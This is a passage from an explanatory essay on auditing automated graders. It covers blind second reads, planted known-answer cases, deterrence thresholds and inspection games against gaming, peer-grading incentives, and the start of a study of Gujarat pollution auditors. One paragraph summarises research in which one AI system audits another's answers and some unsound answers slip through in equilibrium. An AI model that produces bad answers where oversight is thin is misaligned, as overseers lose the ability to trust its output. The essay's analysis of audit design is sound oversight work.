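### Hiding the verdict and reading twice

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes a strict way to keep human verdicts independent. A lecturer graded 35 university exam papers with the students' names masked, and did not look at the AI's output until the human grading was complete. The human and AI scores went into separate spreadsheets, which the lecturer compared only when both sets were final. Hiding the machine's verdict, as Texas does, adds no reads to a check. It may not add time either, since the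 workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment were no faster when they could see suggestions.

Never showing human checkers the grader's verdict would waste some useful information. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own judgments, and an expert later reviewed disagreements. The model had correctly labeled some clues that people overlooked. For example, it labeled an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian.

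Reviewing the disagreements takes little work. If the machine errs on 2% of items and the first reader on 3%, a second reader has to check only 4.9% of the audited items. Suppose the second reader also errs 3% of the time and doesn't know which verdict came from the machine. They will confirm 97% of the machine's real errors and wrongly attribute 3% of the first reader's errors to the machine, so the machine's measured error rate will be 1.97%, close to the true 2%.

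In a more expensive procedure, two people read every item and a third settles their disagreements. Two readers who each err 3% of the time disagree on 5.8% of items, so each check takes 2.06 reads on average. The final verdict is wrong only if at least two of the three people err, which happens on 0.26% of items. Having three people read everything and vote would give the same verdicts but take almost 50% more reads.

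*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) provides a price for short checks. At $12 an hour, three one-minute reads cost 60 cents, compared with 1.7 cents for a verdict from GPT-6 Astra. At 20 cents a read:

| Procedure | Reads per check | Cost per check | Reported error rate (truth: 2%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One blind read | 1 | 20 cents | 4.9% |
| One blind read, plus another if it differs from the machine's verdict | 1.05 | 21 cents | 2.0% |
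| Two blind reads, plus a third if they differ | 2.06 | 41 cents | 2.3% |

The cheaper kind of second read, which covers only decisions on which the first person and the machine disagreed, looks best here, but it can't uncover mistakes they share. To look for those, auditors can also reread a random share of the agreements and weight what they find according to the chance of selection. This helps only if the new reader isn't fooled by the same things.

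The last column assumes that errors are independent, and human errors often aren't. In Jain and colleagues' study, individuals were right 75.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report a similar finding from Wolfe's work on rare targets, that when one of two searchers misses a target, the other tends to miss it too.

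Averaging several people's scores can also make an automated grader look better than it is. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), three people rated each of 198 randomly chosen answers. The language model judge agreed with their average more closely than the people agreed with one another. The paper's likely explanation is that averaging reduces the noise in individual ratings, so this result doesn't show that the judge was better than a single person.

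### Planting cases with known answers

Auditors can measure h directly by mixing in cases whose right answers experts have already settled, without telling checkers which cases these are. The known cases should include both good and bad work, because checkers may make different mistakes on each. Adding one known case for every five real ones makes an audit 20% more expensive, plus the cost of preparing the cases. In an audit of 2,000 real decisions, the 400 known cases would let auditors estimate a 3% human error rate to within about 1.7 points. Split among 20 checkers, that is 20 known cases each, which is enough to notice someone who isn't trying but too few to rank the rest.

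The cases with known answers used to test the human checkers must resemble the real work. If the test cases are easier, the checkers will seem more accurate than they are, and the correction for human error will count some of their mistakes as the grader's.

Known cases can also improve attention. Airports use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage to train and monitor screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). People searched for a rare target letter among similar ones, and the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, the share of real targets that participants found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

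In another experiment, people looked for two different letters, and the extra trials didn't help them find a letter that never appeared in those trials. Similarly, planting only blank essays that were given full marks probably won't make people better at spotting plagiarism.

Other studies are less encouraging about false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also made people report more targets that weren't there.

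Chen and Howe compared known cases with double reading, keeping the initial readers' workload the same. In one arrangement, two people searched each image and a third resolved disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images with known targets, which raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then checked what that person had marked. With simulated tumours, people in the second arrangement found more of the targets but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Known cases are therefore better justified as a way to measure checkers than as a replacement for second reads.

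### When the work is too hard to check

The AI fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers audited the AI and their errors were independent of its errors, they would disagree with it on about 31% of sentences, although it was wrong on only 12.3%. Correcting for human error still works in principle, but a one-point mistake in the assumed human error rate would shift the estimate of the AI's error rate by 1.5 points.

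Checking fewer items and spending longer on each is often better. For this fact-checker, 200 perfect checks would give a margin of 4.6 points. With 2,000 quick checks by the crowdworkers, the margin would be 4.0 points after correction, but only if the auditors know the human error rate exactly and the errors are independent. If a careful check takes ten times as long as a quick one, the careful checks are the safer choice.

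Adding more checkers who can't judge the work may make the audit worse. Beck and colleagues planted several kinds of error in the emissions figures. People caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. If five such people voted independently, the majority would catch only about 18% of those.

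Checkers can still set limits on the error rate for work this hard if they may answer "can't tell" and must point to the specific mistake when they call a verdict wrong. If they examine 2,000 random decisions, demonstrate an error in 60, confirm 1,540 and can't settle 400, the error rate in the sample is between 3% and 23%. Dropping the 400 and reporting 60 out of 1,600 would mean assuming that the grader does as well on the hard cases as on the easy ones.

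The lower limit is more trustworthy than the upper limit, because others can verify evidence such as a fabricated citation or a failed calculation. The upper limit holds only if the checkers missed nothing in the decisions they confirmed. Auditors can test this by planting subtle flaws in sound work, but the results apply only to the kinds of flaw they planted.

Unreliable checkers can also detect a change in the grader's error rate, as long as their own stays the same. If they err independently on 25% of decisions, a 10-point rise in the grader's error rate raises their disagreement with it by 5 points. But if they are only guessing, disagreement stays at 50% regardless of the grader's error rate.

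## What audit rate makes gaming unprofitable?

Checkers who miss gaming distort the audit's estimates and also raise the expected payoff from gaming, because a cheat is caught with probability only pd, where p is the audit rate and d is the probability that a check detects gaming.

### The deterrence threshold

Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs, so explaining crime requires no special theory of the criminal mind. The same reasoning gives the audit rate at which gaming a grader becomes unprofitable.

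Measure everything against honest work. Successful gaming leaves the cheat better off by g, which includes any effort saved. If an audit catches the gaming, the cheat ends up worse off than an honest person by L. The expected payoff of gaming is

(1 − pd) × g − pd × L

This is zero when pd(g + L) = g, so gaming doesn't pay if the audit rate is above

p = g / (d(g + L))

This rate is the deterrence threshold. If L is nine times g and d is 0.8, the threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 10), or 12.5%.

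| Loss from getting caught (L) | Threshold if d = 0.8 | Threshold if d = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no rate deters | no rate deters |
| equal to g | 62.5% | no rate deters |
| 4 times g | 25% | 50% |
| 9 times g | 12.5% | 25% |
| 49 times g | 2.5% | 5% |
| 99 times g | 1.25% | 2.5% |

A threshold of 12.5% requires 12,500 checks for a batch of 100,000 and 1.25 million for a batch of 10 million. The 2,000 checks in the running example would deter a single act of gaming only if L were at least 61.5 times g.

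Under the common policy in the first row, auditors who find gaming correct the score and do nothing else. Someone who is caught is no worse off than an honest person, so gaming is worth trying unless auditors check every decision and catch every case.

The threshold also varies between people. Suppose a gamed essay earns 8 points out of 10, and the school gives a zero to anyone it catches. For a student whose honest essay would earn 6, g is 2 and L is 6, so the threshold is 31%. For a student whose honest essay would earn 1, g is 7 and L is 1, so the threshold is 109%. Even auditing every essay would not deter the second student, because being caught loses them only 1 point compared with writing honestly.

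*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives two examples of real penalties. China's export-control authority fines companies five to ten times their turnover from an unlicensed export. If the turnover is the gain, a tenfold fine leaves the company worse off by nine times the gain, as in the 12.5% example. A fivefold fine raises the threshold to 25%. Virginia charges toll evaders the toll plus a fee of up to $100. A flat fee like this deters small gains much better than large ones. With the full $100 fee and the same d of 0.8, the threshold is about 5% for a $4 toll and 21% for a $20 toll.

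### Limits on the penalty

A heavier penalty lowers the audit rate needed to deter gaming, so it can take the place of checks. Becker pointed out that catching offenders costs money, while a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives it. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and impose enormous penalties on those few.

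He also said this policy could work poorly if judges and juries are unwilling to convict. Some offenders may also enjoy risk, in which case raising the chance of conviction deters them more than raising the penalty by the same percentage. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes in US states that usually showed this pattern.

The most common obstacle is a cap on the penalty. A school can give a zero but can't fine a student $10,000, and a customer can refuse to pay a supplier but can't usually take more than the contract allows. If the cap keeps L at four times g and d is 0.8, an audit rate below 25% won't deter gaming. Auditors who can't afford that rate have to raise d, by giving checkers more time or better tools, or lower g, by fixing the weakness in the grader that makes gaming profitable.

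*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) includes a cap in its model of people who can change their data to get past an automated classifier. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting the loan is worth 2 more than getting caught. Faking saves 0.4, so it stops being profitable when the chance of detection reaches 0.4 / 2, or 20%. If an audit catches a fake 80% of the time (d = 0.8), the required audit rate is 25%.

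The applicant can also fake an income figure for 0.3, which becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection reaches 15%. If the lender checks incomes often enough but rarely checks assets, the applicant will fake the assets instead. To deter gaming, the lender must therefore check often enough on every route that a cheat could use. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that choosing which routes to cover under a fixed inspection budget is computationally hard when people have different but overlapping sets of routes.

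People in the model also differ in how much they would lose if caught. A single audit rate deters those with the most to lose first, and deterring the last few can cost more than their gaming does. Some gaming may therefore remain even at the best affordable rate, so finding it doesn't prove the rate was badly chosen.

### When audits punish honest work

Checkers sometimes mistake honest work for gaming. Let w be the chance that this happens when they check an honest item, and suppose the penalty is the same. An honest person then has an expected loss of pwL, which makes honesty less attractive, and the threshold becomes

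p = g / (d(g + L) − wL)

With L at nine times g and d at 0.8, increasing w from 0 to 5% raises the threshold from 12.5% to 13.2%. If w equals d, checkers flag honest work as often as gamed work, so auditing gives no incentive to be honest. The threshold is then 1/d, which is at least 100%.

The harm to honest people matters more than the small rise in the threshold. If all 100,000 submissions are honest, auditing 13.2% of them produces about 660 wrongful penalties. Raising L to 99 times g cuts the threshold to 1.3% and the number of wrongful penalties to about 67, but each penalty is 11 times as large, so honest people lose slightly more in total.

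Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will choose the heaviest penalty allowed and the fewest checks. If the harm to each wrongly accused person grows faster than the penalty, someone who counts that harm would choose more checks and a milder penalty. In the case they solve, where the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty doesn't depend on how profitable gaming is, so the right response to more profitable gaming is to check more.

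Checking more than the threshold requires is also harmful in their model. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, the effort of faking subtracts 0.2, getting caught is 10 worse than acceptance, and honest applicants get flagged a fifth as often as cheats. Faking stops when the chance of catching a cheat reaches 8%. Raising that chance further deters no more gaming and flags more honest applicants, who stop applying once it passes 50%. The model has only one kind of cheat, with a known gain. With a mix of people, there is no single point at which further checks become useless, but each increase still has to deter enough gaming to justify the extra false accusations.

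### One gamed item or a hundred

At an audit rate of 2% and a d of 0.8, a single gamed item has a 1.6% chance of detection. Somebody who games 100 items has a much higher chance that checkers catch at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.016)¹⁰⁰ = 80%

Whether an audit rate deters systematic gaming depends on what happens after the first detection. If the cheat is penalized only for the item that the audit found, and gaming one item is profitable on average, then gaming 100 items is profitable on average too, and the cheat can accept the occasional penalty and continue.

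A low rate can deter if one detection puts the whole batch at risk. The table compares three rules for a source that submits 100 items:

| When an audit catches one gamed item, the cheat loses | Threshold for gaming one item | Threshold for gaming all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gain on that item, plus 9g | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| The gains on all gamed items, plus 9g for each of them | 12.5% | 0.13% |
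| The gains on all gamed items, plus 9g for each item in the batch, gamed or not | 0.14% | 0.13% |

Under the middle rule, a 2% audit makes gaming unprofitable only at seven items or more. Gaming three items is the most profitable, with an expected gain of about 1.6g. Only the last rule makes gaming a single item too risky, because a cheat who is caught also loses the value of 99 honest items. The threat of losing a long-term contract deters gaming in the same way. Inspection models for arms control have similar features. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), for example, one detection ends the game and the penalty may include repaying all earlier gains.

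These calculations assume that checkers have an independent 80% chance of recognising gaming each time they see it. If they instead always recognise 80% of gaming methods and never recognise the other 20%, a cheat who uses one method for all 100 items has a 69% chance of being caught, not 80%. If the method is one they never recognise, the chance is zero however many items they check. Auditors also have to know which items come from the same source, since someone who submits 100 items under 100 names faces 100 separate small risks.

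Penalties on a whole batch are risky for honest people who submit a lot of work. If checkers wrongly flag 5% of the honest items they see, an honest supplier with 100 items has a 9.5% chance of at least one false accusation at a 2% audit rate. Requiring a second person to confirm every accusation independently, with the same 5% error rate, reduces this to about 0.5%. It would also lower d a little, because the second person will sometimes clear a real cheat. That reduction seems acceptable, because the last rule in the table leaves plenty of room between 0.14% and 2%.

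### When auditors must find audits worthwhile

So far the audit rate has been a fixed number. In practice, someone decides each week whether checking is worth the money, and the decision depends on how much gaming they expect to find. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose a check costs $2, and catching a gamed item saves the auditor $50. There is no stable outcome in which both sides do the same thing every time:

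- If nobody games the grader, the auditor has no reason to check.
- If the auditor never checks, everyone games the grader.
- If everyone games it, the auditor checks everything.
- If the auditor checks everything, gaming stops, and so does the reason for checking.

The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. The cheat is indifferent when the audit rate equals the deterrence threshold. The auditor is indifferent when a check brings in as much as it costs. If s is the share of work that is gamed, c the cost of a check and B the saving from each catch, this means s × d × B = c, so

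s = c / (dB) = 2 / (0.8 × 50) = 5%

The penalty L isn't in this formula. If L rises from 9 to 19 times g, the audit rate falls from 12.5% to 6.25%, but people still game 5% of the work. A heavier penalty deters some gaming at first. The auditor then finds less gaming and cuts back on checks, until gaming is as common as before.

In *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, Spengler (2012) credits this result to the political scientist George Tsebelis and notes that tax evasion research already had a similar model. The result contradicts Becker's conclusion because Becker took the chance of detection as given, whereas in this model it depends on how much the auditor gains from checking. The way to reduce gaming is to make checks cheaper, more accurate or more rewarding for the auditor.

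Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse an AI system that answers questions and a second AI system that decides whether to audit the answers. In equilibrium, the share of sound answers is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

The equilibrium share of sound answers again doesn't depend on the first system's penalty for a bad answer. If the auditor earns 10 for a catch and an audit costs 1, the share is 90% without a penalty for false alarms and 75% with a penalty of 2, because the penalty makes the auditor more reluctant to check and more bad answers get through. The equilibrium also isn't generally stable, so behaviour that adjusts gradually, as it does in training, may not settle there.

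The paradox depends on the details of the game. In Spengler's model, bribery requires a briber and an official who returns the favour. Heavier penalties on the official for returning it reduce completed bribery, but heavier penalties on the briber increase it. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) rebuilt the payoffs using findings from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending.

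The paradox depends on the assumption that the auditor's benefit from a catch doesn't grow with the penalty. If the auditor keeps the fines, doubling the fine makes each catch more valuable, and the equilibrium share of gamed work falls. But letting the auditor keep the fines is risky because it also rewards false accusations.

### Committing to a rate and hiding the draw

The safer option is to fix the audit rate in advance and stick to it. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership, where the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. With the numbers above, the auditor announces a rate just above the deterrence threshold. Gaming is then unprofitable, and the auditor keeps checking even though the checks find nothing.

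| Loss from getting caught (L) | Audit rate, with or without commitment | Work gamed without commitment | Auditor's cost per 100,000 items without commitment | With commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 times g | 12.5% | 5% | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| 19 times g | 6.25% | 5% | $250,000 | $12,500 |
| 99 times g | 1.25% | 5% | $250,000 | $2,500 |

The costs include the checks and $50 for every gamed item that gets through. In each row, the auditor checks almost the same share of work with or without commitment. Without commitment, the auditor checks that much only because there is enough gaming to make it worthwhile. Heavier penalties save money on checks when there is commitment, as Becker expected.

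At exactly the threshold, a potential cheat is indifferent between cheating and obeying the rules. Von Stengel assumes that an indifferent person obeys, because the inspector could otherwise make obeying the better choice with a tiny increase in the rate. Das and colleagues assume instead that people choose whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. In one of their examples, an agency pays 1 to people of a low type and 2 to people of a high type, and the penalty for wrongly claiming the higher payment is 4. Above an audit rate of 25%, false claims are unprofitable, and the agency's average payoff per person is close to 1.9. At exactly 25%, that payoff can fall to 0.25. An auditor should therefore set the rate somewhat above the threshold, especially since g, L and d are only estimates.

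The promise to audit is hard to keep once gaming has stopped, because the checks then look like a waste of money. A law or contract can require them, but the inspector's concern for the future may also be enough. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, finds that an inspector who considers the long-term effects of inspections does as well as one who can commit.

The auditor should announce the rate but keep the selection unpredictable. If people can tell which items will be checked, they do those honestly and game the rest, where the audit rate is zero. Checking every fiftieth item gives an average rate of 2% but deters only people who haven't noticed the pattern. The auditor also has to select the items after submission, when nobody can change the work. To show that the selection is fair, the auditor can base it on a public random number, such as a lottery result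 announced after the deadline. Anyone can then work out which items should have been checked, which makes it harder to skip checks unnoticed.

If people can see when a quota of inspections has been used up, they can cheat safely afterwards. Suppose an inspector has one inspection for two periods, and the penalty is nine times the gain. A cheat who sees the inspection happen in the first period knows that the second is safe. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1 in 11 and otherwise save the inspection for the second. In his version where the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, people obey the rules while inspections remain and break them at every opportunity afterwards.

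When work arrives continuously, a separate random draw for each item keeps the chance of a check the same throughout. The number of checks then varies a little. At a rate of 2%, a batch of 100,000 items would usually produce between about 1,910 and 2,090 checks.

Hiding the audit rate is usually a mistake, because people respond to the rate they believe in. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that if people think audits are rarer than they are, the auditor pays for the extra audits but gets no extra deterrence from them. Secrecy could help where people overestimate the rate, though they may learn the actual rate from experience.

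### Checking only the claims worth faking

Economists have studied a related problem, known as costly state verification, since a 1979 paper by Robert Townsend. A borrower knows how well a project went, and the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. If the lender must either always or never inspect a given report, the cheapest arrangement is an ordinary loan, in which the borrower repays a fixed amount and the lender inspects only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. Nobody would falsely claim to be able to repay, so those reports need no inspection.

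The same applies to graders. People game a grader to pass, so deterring them requires checking only passes. In the running example, moving all 2,000 checks to the 62,100 passes would raise the audit rate on passes from 2% to 3.2%. But those checks wouldn't find any false fails, which are that grader's more common mistake.

Das and colleagues show how to set audit rates for scores with several levels so that every false claim is equally unattractive. Suppose three grades pay bonuses of $100, $200 and $300, and a false claim costs $1,000 if an audit catches it. Someone who deserves the bottom grade gains $100 by falsely claiming the second, so checkers need to catch just over 10% of such claims. Falsely claiming the top grade gains that person $200, so checkers need to catch a little over 20%. The bottom grade needs no checks. If every grade had the same rate, it would have to be the top grade's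 rate.

In Das and colleagues' model, an auditor who adjusts the rates after seeing how many people claim each grade does no better than one who fixes them in advance, even if claims to top grades suddenly rise. The result assumes that no single person can noticeably change the overall distribution of claims, so it may not hold for a grader with a few very large users. It also assumes that the auditor knows how many people deserve each grade. For cases where the auditor doesn't know this and the mix keeps changing, Das and colleagues propose a method that learns the rates over many rounds.

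Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png added two ideas to this field in 1989. They showed that audits should generally be random, because a certain check is more than honesty requires, and that people whom an audit finds honest should receive a reward. A reward of R for each honest item that passes an audit lowers the threshold to

p = g / (d(g + L + R))

With L at nine times g and d at 0.8, a reward of 2g for passing an audit lowers the audit rate needed to deter gaming from 12.5% to 10.4%. A reward is useful where rules cap the penalty, and it also compensates honest people for the trouble of an audit. But when most people are honest, the auditor pays the reward at almost every check, so it makes sense only if checks are expensive compared with g.

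### How a long gap between audits weakens deterrence

A promise to audit deters only people who believe it, and they may start to doubt it after a period without audits. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a company that doesn't know whether its inspector can audit at a normal rate. Each period without an audit gives the company more reason to think the inspector can't.

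For instance, a supplier submits a batch of graded work every month. It believes there is a 90% chance that the audit office is working normally and checks 20% of batches, and a 10% chance that the office is short of staff and checks only 2%. The expected audit rate is 18.2%, above a threshold of 12.5%. The chance of a month without an audit is 98% if the office is short of staff and 80% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each month without an audit multiplies the odds of a staff shortage by 0.98 / 0.80, or 1.225.

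| Months in a row without an audit | Supplier's probability that the office is short of staff | Expected audit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 23% | 15.8% |
| 10 | 46% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 87% | 4.4% |

After ten months without an audit, the audit rate a supplier expects is below the threshold, and a supplier who thinks only about the current batch would start to cheat. Even when the office is working normally, about 11% of suppliers would go that long without an audit by chance.

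Lukyanov proves a stronger result for companies that also care about the future, in a setting where one detected violation ends the relationship. If a working inspector audits more often, even at low effort, than one who lacks capacity, then under certain conditions every company that weighs costs and benefits will cheat after a long enough run without audits. This holds even if a working inspector makes the maximum effort, because the company can't see that effort. But for a company that cares a lot about the future, the run needed for the proof can be extremely long, and Lukyanov doesn't prove that such a run will occur.

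An audit that finds nothing can reverse the process. In the example, one audit after the ten quiet months cuts the odds of a staff shortage by a factor of ten and raises the expected audit rate to 18.6%. The auditor could therefore limit how long anyone goes without an audit, for example by raising the chance of selection as the gap grows. Guaranteeing an audit after exactly ten months would be a mistake, because the supplier would know when to behave.

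Steady capacity also helps. Suppose the office could guarantee an 11% audit rate even when short of staff by lowering its normal rate from 20% to 19%. The supplier's initial estimate would still be 18.2%, but it would fall only to 17.2% after ten months without an audit.

Publishing the number of audits each month might work better than either remedy, because a supplier could then learn from everyone's audits, not just its own. With 100 suppliers, the office does about 20 audits in a normal month and about two during a staff shortage, so one month's figure would usually show whether auditing had dropped. The figure would have to include audits that found nothing, because a short list of caught cheats could mean either that few suppliers cheat or that the office checks few of them.

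## Do random checks keep human graders and inspectors honest?

An audit of an automated grader depends on people reading carefully, but bored or hurried checkers may be tempted to skim. Students who grade each other's essays and inspectors who measure a factory's pollution can also be tempted to save effort. An employer can try to keep such people honest by comparing their results with each other's, or with a trusted expert's on a few random items.

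### Paying graders to agree

Comparing graders with each other doesn't require an expert. In the simplest scheme, two people grade the same essay and each earns a reward if their grades match. Economists call this and related schemes peer prediction. If everyone else reads the essays and reports honestly, a grader is most likely to get a match by doing the same, so honest grading is an equilibrium.

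But graders can also agree without reading the essays. Suppose half of the essays are good, and a careful reader judges 80% of them correctly, with errors that are independent of other readers' errors. Two careful readers then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of essays. If both instead pass the long essays and fail the short ones, they agree on all of them. A lone careful reader among graders who judge by length would earn less, because careful grades match length-based ones only half the time if length has nothing to do with quality.

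Newer schemes score two graders by how often they agree on shared essays, minus how often they agree on different essays. Graders who pass everything score zero, because they agree equally often in both cases. But graders who judge only by length still score well. If half of the essays are long, their grades match on 100% of shared essays and 50% of different ones, for a score of 0.5. Careful readers match on 68% and 50%, for a score of only 0.18.

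Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no scheme can avoid this problem in every setting if it relies only on the graders' reports, without advance information about how honest grades would be distributed. For any two patterns of reports, such a scheme rewards one at least as well as the other. In some class, grading by essay length could produce that pattern and grading by quality could produce the other. The reports don't reveal which feature the students used, and reading takes effort, so every student in that class is better off grading by length.

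It is less clear whether people do this in practice. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported truthfully under peer prediction, and one in which participants colluded on uninformative answers.

### A few trusted checks and flat pay otherwise

The alternative that Gao and colleagues analyse needs some trusted grades. With probability p, a teaching assistant also grades the essay, and the student's reward depends on how well the two grades agree. Otherwise the student gets a fixed amount. Let c be the cost of reading carefully, H the expected reward at a check for a careful student, and B the expected reward at a check for the best grade that a student can give without reading. Careful reading pays if pH − c is at least pB, so the lowest audit rate that works is

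p = c / (H − B)

The fixed amount drops out of the formula because careful and lazy students both get it. The formula is a version of the deterrence threshold, with the effort saved divided by the expected loss from a check.

Suppose a student earns $10 when their grade on a checked essay matches the assistant's. Careful students match on 80% of essays, students who grade by length match on 50%, and students value the effort of reading an essay at 60 cents. The expected pay for a checked essay is then $8 for careful students (H) and $5 for those who grade by length (B), so the assistant must check 20% of essays.

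Now replace the fixed amount with a peer-prediction reward, so that unchecked students earn $10 for matching another student:

| Expected payoff per essay | Everyone reads carefully | Everyone grades by length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward if the assistant checks | $8.00 | $5.00 |
| Reward if not, under peer prediction | $6.80 | $10.00 |
| Cost of reading | $0.60 | none |

Adding peer prediction makes random checks much less effective. With it, at an audit rate of 20%, a class that grades by length earns $9.00 per essay and a careful class earns $6.44. The careful class earns more only when the audit rate is above 61%. If everyone else grades by length, persuading a single student to start reading the essays takes an audit rate of 70%.

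Gao and colleagues prove that this kind of hybrid needs at least as many trusted checks as flat pay if it meets one condition. The condition is that if reading took no effort and the assistant never checked, grading by the easily spotted feature would still be an equilibrium and would pay more than honest grading. The example meets it, since $10 is more than $6.80. So do all the peer-prediction schemes of this general kind that Gao and colleagues knew of, under some technical assumptions about the rewards and an easily spotted feature that takes each possible value equally often.

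Peer prediction gives each student a reason to do whatever the group does, so if the group has settled on the easy option, the checks have to outweigh the incentive to follow it. Under flat pay, the checks only have to make careful reading the best choice for each student individually, whatever the others do.

The result assumes that reading an essay improves a student's chances at a check by enough to be worthwhile. If grades based on essay length matched the assistant's 75% of the time, the advantage from reading would be worth only 50 cents, which is less than reading costs the student. Even checking every essay would not make students read, and the employer would have to raise the reward.

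### Checking some grades more often than others

A teaching assistant can keep students' grading just as honest with less work by letting the chance of a check depend on the grade the student gives. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, study essays that either pass or fail. In their model, a student earns a reward R when a check confirms the grade, and nothing otherwise.

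When most essays are good, the lazy strategy is to pass everything. Let P(pass, fail) be the chance that one careful reader would pass an essay and another would fail it, and P(fail, fail) the chance that both would fail it. If the assistant checks all grades at the same rate, that rate must be at least

(c / R) / (P(fail, fail) − P(pass, fail))

Suppose 72% of essays deserve to pass, as in the running example, and the students and the assistant are each right 90% of the time when they read carefully. The two probabilities are then 23.4% and 9%. With a reward of $10 and a reading cost of 60 cents, the assistant has to check 42% of essays. The rate is this high because a student who passes everything matches the assistant 68% of the time, compared with 82% for a careful reader.

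With separate rates for each grade and one student per essay, the same conditions require checks on 15% of passes and 31% of fails. The assistant reads 20% of the essays, less than half as many as before. Students who pass every essay now have few chances to earn the reward, while careful readers can also earn it on the essays they fail.

Zarkoob and colleagues prove that the best scheme of this kind bases each student's chance of being checked only on the grade that student gave. When several students grade the same essay, the assistant may therefore read it to check one student and leave the others unchecked. Checking them all would create more work overall, because it would remove the difference between the check rates for passes and fails. The proof covers only pass-or-fail grades, and the instructor has to know roughly how common good work is.

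### When agreement between graders saves money

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) view peer prediction more favourably in *Spot Check Equivalence*. A scheme's spot check equivalence is the share of tasks that an ideal spot-checking scheme would have to compare with the truth to motivate people equally well. A value of 0 means the scheme does no better than paying at random, and 1 means it does as well as checking every task. Motivating people better here means sustaining a given level of effort with less total pay.

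In the main simulation, 50 workers each label 50 tasks, with five workers per task and pay based on rank. The error rates for careful work come from a real crowdsourcing dataset. When workers' effort was moderately high (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), scoring them on simple agreement with each other was as effective as checking more than 60% of the tasks. More elaborate schemes, which measure how much one worker's labels reveal about another's, were as effective as checking slightly less than 50%.

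The simulation and Gao and colleagues' earlier model make different assumptions about laziness, which is why their results seem to conflict. Lazy workers in the simulation give random labels, so they disagree with each other and lose money, while lazy students in the earlier model agree perfectly because they all see the same easily observed feature. The earlier model also fixes the size of the payments, whereas an employer who can double the reward at each check needs only half as many checks.

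Xu and colleagues accept that easy-to-judge features remain a serious problem. For instance, people who label chatbot answers can tell much faster whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. One later scheme tries to use this by paying careful graders to predict what careless graders will say.

Peer agreement can save money when expert checks are expensive and no obvious shortcut would lead lazy graders to the same answer. In the simulation, experts would have to check more than 300 of the 500 tasks to replace simple agreement. At $10 per check, that would cost over $3,000, while comparing workers' labels costs almost nothing if each task is getting five labels anyway. The saving is much smaller when workers put in little effort, because a careful worker's labels are then compared with careless ones. More elaborate agreement schemes also need many tasks per worker, while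 simple agreement works equally well with few.

Peer agreement seems a good check on people sorting photographs of animals but a poor one on essay graders, who could agree just by glancing at length, spelling and handwriting. Even where agreement works, a few trusted checks are worth keeping, because nothing else would reveal that everyone had found a shortcut.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

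Real inspectors have more at stake than students, and they often work for the people they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of this system with the state's regulator over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the reform.

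Under the old system, factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors apparently didn't take all the measurements. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of the ordinary plants met the legal limit, with 73% just below it. When independent engineers measured the same plants, 59% were above the limit and 19% were just below it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

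The reform changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from about $700 to $1,050.

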